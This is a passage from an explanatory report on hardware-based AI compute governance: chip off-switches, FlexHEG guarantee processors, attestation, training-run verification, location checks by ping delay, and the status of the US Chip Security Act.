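*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to remove the single point of failure. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block would do one small job that the chip can't work without, such as sending data left if the address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each would also have its own allowance and count only the operations that pass through it. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop doing its job and spoil the wider calculation. An attacker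 would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them.

The circuitry would need space for roughly 40,000 transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator and counter account for the rest.

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would increase the transistor count by about 0.5 per cent. That figure excludes the wiring that carries nonces and permits, as well as most of the engineering. Designers would have to put the blocks where they wouldn't slow the chip, make sure no useful path bypassed them, and test them all.

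Renewing the permits also requires data to leave the cluster. The paper estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces (random numbers) per renewal, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and the example cluster would send about 5 gigabytes and need 320 million signed permits at every renewal. Companies that keep a cluster offline for security may object to this traffic, since stolen data could be made to look just like the nonces.

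A permit can also fail when nobody has broken a rule. If, for illustration, each block wrongly rejected one valid permit in a billion, the cluster's 320 million blocks would have a failure at about every third renewal. The chips in a training run wait for one another, so one failure could stop the whole job. Nobody has measured the actual error rate. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the methods that chipmakers already use for other repeated circuits should reduce the risk.

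Repetition also offers less protection if all the blocks share a flaw. A brief voltage disturbance might make many identical blocks accept a bad permit at once. The proposed defence is to vary the timing and include several designs, one of which uses no cryptography. For that design, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 of those bits, which the permit must contain. A hundred permits over five years would reveal at most half the bits, so an attacker who had saved every permit would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take about a year.

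Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect against voltage attacks and against methods that recover secrets from a chip's power use. The main design stores only a public key, so it has no secrets to recover, but some of the backup designs do. The doubt about voltage attacks applies to all the designs. The design exists only on paper, and Ansari rates off-switches as needing research.

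### A guard between the chip and the network

The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal mentioned earlier would guard each chip with a separate "guarantee processor". *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which this processor shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. All data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it.

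Guarantee processors could measure a job spread over many chips if each one attached a signed record of the FLOP used so far to the results it passed on. Adding up these records, without counting any work twice, would give the total for the finished model. But a guarantee processor might have no independent way to check what a closed-source accelerator reports about its internal work. It could rely most on its own clock and its measurements of the traffic it handles.

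The authority could change the rules by sending signed updates, and the guarantee processor could stop a chip that had gone, say, three months without one. An authority could misuse that power to impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest always letting owners return to a permanent minimum set of rules, perhaps just a limit on cluster size.

The enclosure would contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties would change if it were cut. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged. If the sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses throughout it. IBM and others already sell sealed enclosures for cryptographic processors, but AI accelerators produce much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that 700 watts passing from an H100-sized chip through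 2 centimetres of copper would make the inside about 42°C hotter than the outside. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would be at 62°C, which suggests that cooling is an engineering problem that would not rule out the enclosure. The calculation assumes solid copper and does not include the sensors.

Encrypting all the traffic between chips would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power if the GPU did the work itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1 or 2 per cent increase in the cost of the whole system, or 5 per cent if regulation required it. Dedicated encryption circuits would therefore be important. False alarms would also add to the cost. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in a hundred years on average, the example cluster would lose 320 chips a year, worth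 about $11 million at the H100's launch price.

FlexHEG's weak point is that it depends entirely on the enclosure and the processor inside it. Someone could also divert accelerators before the factory added the guarantee processor, unless the two were cryptographically paired so that neither worked alone.

Prototypes have covered only parts of the system. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) rated the components between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale and gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept then under way, which used ordinary parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and did not aim to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne reported that by April 2025 there was also a prototype that measured power from outside the accelerator.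 They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year after their report, Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research.

### Holding out against a state

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) says these schemes closely resemble the digital locks that companies put on films and games. He argues that a state that can buy large numbers of the chips can usually overcome their physical protections. The worst case is a flaw common to all the chips, because once an attacker has found it, unlocking another chip costs almost nothing. At a minimum, he wants the cost of an attack to rise in proportion to the number of chips.

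Even that may not be enough against a well-funded attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design meant to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. Spread over the 32,000 chips in the example cluster, that budget comes to about $31,000 per chip, close to the H100's launch price. Days of laboratory work on every chip might cost more than that, but an attack that workers could repeat on an assembly line probably wouldn't.

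The published evidence doesn't settle whether a state could defeat a chip's tamper protections. Petrie and colleagues found that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but could not establish whether states can do it or what each additional chip would cost them. O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion-beam tools attackers can use to study and alter chips are getting cheaper. However, the smallest features of modern AI chips are too fine for the most common ion-beam tools to edit. A state might do better to interfere with the design or the factory. Ansari points out that a hidden flaw introduced there could reach an entire production run. Inspectors could look for such flaws by taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

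Defenders of on-chip controls reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect if tampering leaves visible traces. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but can't physically prevent it. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If an owner had altered 1,000 of the cluster's 32,000 chips, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that the seals reliably show damage and that the owner has declared every chip.

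Petrie and Aarne think seals that reveal tampering are enough to verify what an owner has already done. Seals can't guarantee future behaviour, because an owner who no longer minds being caught can break them and start training. To guarantee future behaviour, Petrie and Aarne would use enclosures that disable the chip when someone tampers with it, but it is still unclear whether a state could defeat them. Seals also do little about smuggled chips, the problem that led Foster to propose expiring licences, because inspectors don't know where those chips are.

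## Proof of what a chip has run

Evidence of what a chip has computed has to come from the chip itself, the developer, or instruments attached to the machine. An unbroken seal shows only that nobody has opened the chip, and an expired licence only stops it from working. Remote attestation already supplies a little evidence of what a chip has run.

### Remote attestation, step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* traced the process on an H100:

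1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses in the chip. Every chip gets a different key, which only a security processor inside the GPU can read. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts, it computes fingerprints of its firmware and mixes them with the secret to make another key, the attestation key. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different key. The chip uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
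3. The checker's software collects the five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
4. The checker's software requests a report and includes a nonce. The chip returns 64 records, which contain fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs them with the attestation key.
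5. The checker's software downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct fingerprints for that firmware and driver, and compares the two sets. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

A checker who distrusts Nvidia can't rely on Nvidia's list. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two sides could instead make a list together by simulating a correct start-up.

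### What attestation proves today

Confidential computing systems hand over secrets only after a check succeeds. The computer's main processor keeps the customer's virtual machine (a software computer running inside the physical one) in encrypted memory that the cloud company can't read. The processor attests to the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU attests to its own firmware. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after these checks succeed.

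The H100 left gaps in this protection besides its unencrypted links to other GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it doesn't encrypt its own memory either, which the next generation was designed to do. The H100 does block most outside access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that in confidential mode, all but about 0.2 per cent of some 4.2 million attempts to read its control registers from the host computer returned zero. But 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia hasn't published what those registers do.

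A successful check establishes that Nvidia made the chip, that its firmware is a version Nvidia approved, and that the virtual machine started with known software. It doesn't establish how much computing the chip then did, since the same program can run for an hour or for three months, or the purpose, since the data can arrive after the measurement. A report covers only the chip that sent it, so a company could attest for 10,000 chips in one building and never mention 20,000 in another.

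Attestation also covers only the moment of the check, so an owner could pass it and later restart the chip with different firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, or surprise requests that the chip must answer quickly. Location checks would time the same kind of signed reply.

### Tying a model to its code and data

A workload certificate would extend the signed report from the firmware to a whole job. For a training run, it might contain fingerprints of the code, the data, the starting parameters and the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the model could then compute its fingerprint and look for a matching certificate.

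*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of a training platform. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform returns the trained model with a signed record of what went into it. So far the prototype handles only simple models for images and tables, and anyone relying on the record has to trust whoever runs the platform.

In the FlexHEG design, the signed records that a guarantee processor attaches to intermediate results would hold similar information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests including fingerprints of the training data, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which files it had used. Proving that a model had not learned from certain data, such as data on dangerous viruses, would be harder because a fingerprint does not show what a file is about, and the paper says only that such proof may be possible.

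Baker and colleagues describe what certificates would require on a large cluster. The owner would declare whether a job was training a model or running one, and where in memory the parameters and data would be. Software on the chips would check the declaration and sign the result. It couldn't record only what entered and left the cluster, because an owner could disguise a model as some other output or generate training data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. Each chip would also have to confirm that its neighbours were following the same procedure, because otherwise an owner could mix in chips that kept no records.

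An owner might also hide a certificate. To discourage this, the chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it had issued, or an authority could compare the certificates with the total time the chips had been available. Over 90 days, the 32,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples has about 69 million chip-hours. If the certificates accounted for 60 million of them, the other 9 million would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The authority would need to know whether the chips had really been idle or under repair during those hours.

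One of FlexHEG's designers argues in an essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, that developers can't yet prove how they trained a model without giving someone full access to it. The designer proposes a three-year research programme, costing around $30 million, to develop a mature prototype of a guarantee processor. The designer considers purely mathematical alternatives far too expensive for AI at present. These include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

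### When the party being checked holds the chip

Attestation and hardware-signed certificates can be trusted only if their keys stay secret. Academic teams with physical access to the machines have extracted attestation secrets from commercial chips, and SecurityWeek reports that the latest of these attacks also undermines attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

AMD replied in October 2025 that its product is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind and that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. That position makes some sense for the cloud, where the customer mainly fears remote intruders and the cloud company guards the building. Under a rule on AI training, however, the regulator wants to check the company that guards the building, and that company may have the machine for years with nobody watching.

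The chip's maker could revoke the certificate for an extracted key, but only after learning of the extraction, which the owner would have strong reason to hide. Attestation is therefore reasonable evidence about a machine held by a neutral party, but much weaker evidence about one held by an owner determined to cheat, unless inspectors or cameras also monitor the hardware.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough for checks between rival states. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. They calculate that if a hardware flaw forced owners to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion.

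### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

An inspector can rely less on the developer's chips by repeating some of the work on other machines. The developer supplies a training transcript, a record detailed enough for someone else to follow:

1. Before training, the developer records the program, the settings, the random starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, it regularly saves the state of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends the inspector a fingerprint of each one. The fingerprints fix the record before the developer knows which parts the inspector will test.
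3. The inspector chooses segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each, the inspector loads the opening checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the inspector do this in a data centre that both sides trust, because the transcript contains the developer's code and data. Individual chips could also save occasional signed fingerprints of their memory, which would tie the transcript to real hardware. The paper estimates that this method is one to five years away.

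If 1 per cent of the segments are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. That 95 per cent chance is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million.

The amount of computing an inspector has to repeat does depend on the length of the segments. If the 90-day example run had 10,000 segments, each would cover about 13 minutes of work by the whole cluster, and repeating 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the original computing. An inspector would need nearly 1,000 H100s for three months. With 100,000 segments, the same chips could finish in nine days, but the developer would have to save the whole model every 78 seconds.

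Random sampling reliably finds widespread fraud but often misses small changes. If only 0.1 per cent of segments are false, a sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of including one, and the inspector would need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. Small changes can matter because, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, a few pieces of training data may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A developer might also join parts of two different runs, leaving a single false segment at the join. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment to look for signs of such breaks, including sudden jumps in the parameters.

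An inspector may be able to reproduce a segment of training even if the developer invented the training history. A developer could write "training" code that only copies in parameters prepared earlier, and the inspector would get the same result by running it. The inspector therefore has to examine the code as well. Other defences include requiring provably random starting parameters and data order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model had just seen. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that experiments with them have been limited. A random data order is impossible when a model generates its own training material as it learns, which happens in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

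Repeating a training run without its original starting parameters won't reproduce the original result, even if the repeat is done honestly. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that runs from different random starts produce different but equally valid parameters. It proposes judging whether the saved checkpoints look like those of a genuine run, but this test can reject honest developers or accept dishonest ones.

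### Whether a computation repeats exactly

The comparison between checkpoints is simplest if an honest repeat gives exactly the same numbers. On ordinary AI systems it often doesn't, because computers round the result of each step and chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

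65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second sum loses the 1 because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. In another example, two Nvidia chips multiplied the same short lists of numbers, and one got 0 while the other got 0.0020. Over a training run, such differences can accumulate until the models differ. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that exact repeats require a single chip architecture.

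Badash and colleagues found a way around that restriction for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. They fed specially chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips to work out the order of addition, the rounding and the internal precision. The H100's generation adds 16 products to a running total in a single stage, while its predecessor uses two stages. They then wrote a program that imitates each design on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPUs exactly in all 100,000 random tests. The chip's owner doesn't have to change anything or accept a slowdown, but the program the inspector runs is slow. They haven't yet applied the method to a complete model, which would require working out the details of other operations too.

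Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, solved the problem for a complete model with software that fixes the order of every addition, the rounding, the random numbers and the sequence of the data. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same result to the last bit. At the speeds they measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step and well over two years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

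Standard software trained the same design about five times as fast on the same machines, or nearly seven times as fast counting the time Open-1B spent computing a fingerprint at every step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the fingerprinting time by doing that work on the GPU. At a fifth of the normal speed, the 90-day example run would take about 15 months. Open-1B also used far less computation than that run, roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and its makers published all of its data and code, which a commercial developer wouldn't do.

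The less demanding option is to accept small differences between the original run and the repeat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that training steps repeated on different hardware matched the originals closely enough for its checks, although longer segments produced larger errors. When the researchers repeated the work of finished models, using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might hide harmful changes within the allowed differences, and that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against someone trying to exploit them.

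### Evidence from outside the chip

Repeating a declared run doesn't reveal an undeclared one on the same machines. Baker and colleagues propose detecting undeclared runs using separate devices that both sides have examined, such as power meters and network taps, which copy data passing along a cable. These devices could be fitted to chips already in use.

Depending on the job, an AI chip may use less than 1 per cent of its computing capacity or around 90 per cent, and its power consumption is an imprecise guide to how much it is using. Taps between individual chips would record the most data, but would require changes to some of the fastest and most closely guarded hardware in the cluster. Taps between servers would be easier to install, but at about 100 gigabytes per second each would fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues expect that,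 without substantial further research, cheats could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about the cheating and how loyal those employees are.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, combines taps with sampled re-computation. The taps would fingerprint all the traffic they could see and send the inspector only the signed fingerprints, while the owner kept the data. The inspector would then pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data in a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there would repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed form. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each would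 use its own processors for the critical checks and compare the results.

The draft's target cost is below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent, or $340 for an H100 at its launch price. The draft describes a design but reports no measurements, and the design would require continuous monitoring of who entered the data centre and what they touched. The author also worries about false alarms. A software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit could cause a fingerprint mismatch, as cheating could, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate.

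## Location checks on exported chips

Checking which country a chip is in is much easier than proving what it has run. The chip needs a secret key, which Nvidia's data-centre chips already have, and someone has to run computers in known places to send it queries. American lawmakers want these checks because US export rules depend on where a chip ends up, and officials lose track of many chips after a foreign distributor resells them. Of the controls that rely on the chip itself, location checks have come closest to becoming law.

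### From delay to distance

A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. This exchange is a ping. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space, and a ping has to travel both ways:

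maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The chip is usually much nearer, because cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. If signing took 5 milliseconds, it would add 500 km to the limit. The server can reduce the effect of congestion by repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply.

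A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can be made to look farther away than it is, but never nearer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls delay one-sided evidence. A fast reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip isn't in China. A slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Singapore with a bad connection.

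The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies only to fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave towers could be almost 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed wherever the difference mattered.

The time allowed for a reply depends on geography. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so at fibre speed a reply within 20 milliseconds is enough. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for signing.

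With several servers, the delay in each reply defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe methods that estimate the chip's most likely position from all the delays together. Such an estimate can be more precise, but an owner could shift it by delaying the replies to some servers more than others. The added delay would only enlarge the circles, which would still contain the chip.

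### Protecting the key

A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. If a smuggler took an H100 from Malaysia to Shenzhen, extracted its key and copied it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, a landmark server there would receive valid replies within a millisecond or two. The chip would appear to still be in Malaysia.

The method therefore works only if the key is stored in the chip and nowhere else, and the owner can't read it. The computer in Kuala Lumpur would then have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra journey would show up in the delay. Every Nvidia chip has a different key, so a smuggler would have to extract each key separately. But a smuggler would have physical access to the chips, like the researchers who have extracted attestation secrets.

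Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint based on small physical differences between chips. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Alpay and Alpay made a similar fingerprint by measuring how long different parts of a GPU take to reach its memory, and it stayed stable through six hours of heavy use. It also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, but they were different models, and a regulator would need to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model. An owner could also copy a stable fingerprint by measuring it once and programming another computer to report the same numbers, unless each check required a new measurement that the owner couldn't predict.

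### Tests on real chips

Alpay and Alpay also used rented GPUs to test how closely delay can locate a chip. In their first attempt, they measured delays between a machine in Sofia and 30 reference points. Even the most useful point gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and the area where the circles overlapped excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, gave much better results. For an Nvidia B200, 169 devices responded. One was discarded because it reported an impossibly short delay from far away, and the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km from it. An older V100 had no reliable device so close, and the result was correct only to within 270 km. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

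These results are good evidence that delay can identify a country when enough measuring points are nearby. But the false locations were spread around the world, so the tests don't show that the method could tell northern Vietnam from southern China. The timed replies also came from the host computer's network connection, not the GPU. The fingerprint was supposed to link the two, but a full snapshot of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, far too long to fit in a reply timed in milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay offer the method for owners who cooperate.

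Researchers have demonstrated the signed version on H100s in Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*. By the formula above, that accuracy requires a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark server must be very close to the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. A chip-security specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described a coarser check, one that could tell North America from north-east Asia.

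The servers would be cheap. Transformer reports an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and $12.5 million would buy fewer than 400 H100s at their launch price. IAPS researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

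The larger difficulty is that smugglers usually divert chips before anyone switches them on. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate delay-based checks as highly effective but acknowledge that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A diverted chip may never respond to a ping, but the same is true of a chip that is broken, in storage, or in a data centre with no outside connection, so an official would still have to find out why it had not responded. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's original proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore suggests using location data to decide where to investigate.

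### Nvidia's fleet software

Some large owners already track the location of their chips for their own security. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google does this with its in-house AI chips, citing two people who knew the company's operations.

Nvidia announced a location-checking tool for its customers in December 2025. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that uses the chip's confidential-computing features and measures the communication delay with Nvidia's servers. It was to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services and to work first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia presented it as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs.

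Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). While the software remains optional, it can't do much against smugglers, who have no reason to install it. It could do more if the government required every foreign buyer to enrol, because a chip that never appeared in the system would then stand out. The software's existence weakens the argument that nobody has built this kind of location check.

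### Inspections, returned chips and registries

Inspectors can also check chips in person by comparing the serial numbers on a sample with the numbers that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but costly and intrusive. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has too little money and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, but no system for this exists yet.

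Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. A signed reply from each chip would be harder to fake than a sticker. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, look for tampered stickers and test that the machines work.

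Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as moderately effective. They think more highly of asking the owner, at short notice, to return particular chips. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of its chips and the exporter asked for 20 at random, the owner would have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of still having all 20. Avellar and Grunewald class this method as relatively invasive because the owner would have to remove working chips from its servers each time.

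All these methods depend on knowing which chips should be where. Export filings record what a company shipped over time but not what a data centre holds today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although foreign data centres in a special approval programme must keep them and report twice a year. Resale makes the records less reliable. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. The original seller generally isn't liable for what a reseller does unless the seller knew of a planned diversion.

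A registry would fill this gap by recording each chip's serial number, location and current user, updated at every sale. Officials could then see which chips had stopped reporting and whom to ask about them. The registry would still rely on owners to report sales honestly, so officials would need to check it with inspections or pings.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name a week later, with Foster as a cosponsor. The House bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. A House amendment filed that August extended the deadline to a year.

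In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, a result recorded in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The same month the two lead sponsors asked the Commerce Secretary to begin some of the measures without waiting for the law. Their letter, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), conceded that "no tool is foolproof". In June Huizenga offered a further version for inclusion in the annual defence bill, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By then the bill had changed a good deal:

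| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies location | Any mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
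| Study of stronger measures | Due after one year; must cover ways to check a chip's work and to alter the functions of smuggled chips | Due after two years; doesn't mention either by name |
| Adopting stronger measures | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |
| Registry of locations and users | Optional | Optional |

The June version of the bill gives Commerce four kinds of mechanism to choose from. The first is periodic on-site audits or inventories. The second is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. The third is pings to a landmark server, and the fourth is anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill began as a mandate for location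 verification, but this version could become law without requiring ping checks on any chip.

The act would also exempt chips in the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Commerce couldn't use it to demand location checks that require physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and ordinary export powers couldn't deal with the foreign competition, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

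Under the bill's June wording, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June wording doesn't prohibit them. A separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law, and the bill leaves open whether those powers extend to a kill switch.

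As of 9 December 2026, the act was part of the House's final version of the defence bill but had not become law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of chips to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) described the provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators may have changed the June wording, as they did with another export-control measure in the same package.

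### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), the association's president objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips.

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster said the company's representatives responded to discussion of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill recalling private conversations, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it is consistent with what Nvidia has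 built, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

The two sides may be answering different questions. Software that tells an honest customer which country its chips are in clearly works, but nobody has publicly shown that the same check would withstand an owner trying to extract the chip's key in a laboratory. CSIS found that an earlier draft of the bill didn't specify how to verify location if someone had compromised the protected part of the chip, or what would happen to users who faked their signals.

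Estimates of the time needed differ for a similar reason. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, which made the original 180-day deadline look unrealistic to some critics. But Petrie notes that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and one IAPS estimate was that a system could be ready in as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The shorter estimate is plausible for a firmware update that locates chips whose owners cooperate. Stronger protection for the key might need new hardware, which the act wouldn't require.

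Trade associations also objected that many data centres have no outside connection and so couldn't answer pings. The later versions largely meet this objection by allowing audits and company statements. The associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that nobody can prove this without first deploying the technology.

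Some companies oppose the bill, but *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply signed a letter supporting it. GeoComply sells location checks and could gain business from the law.

### Periodic inspections and long deadlines

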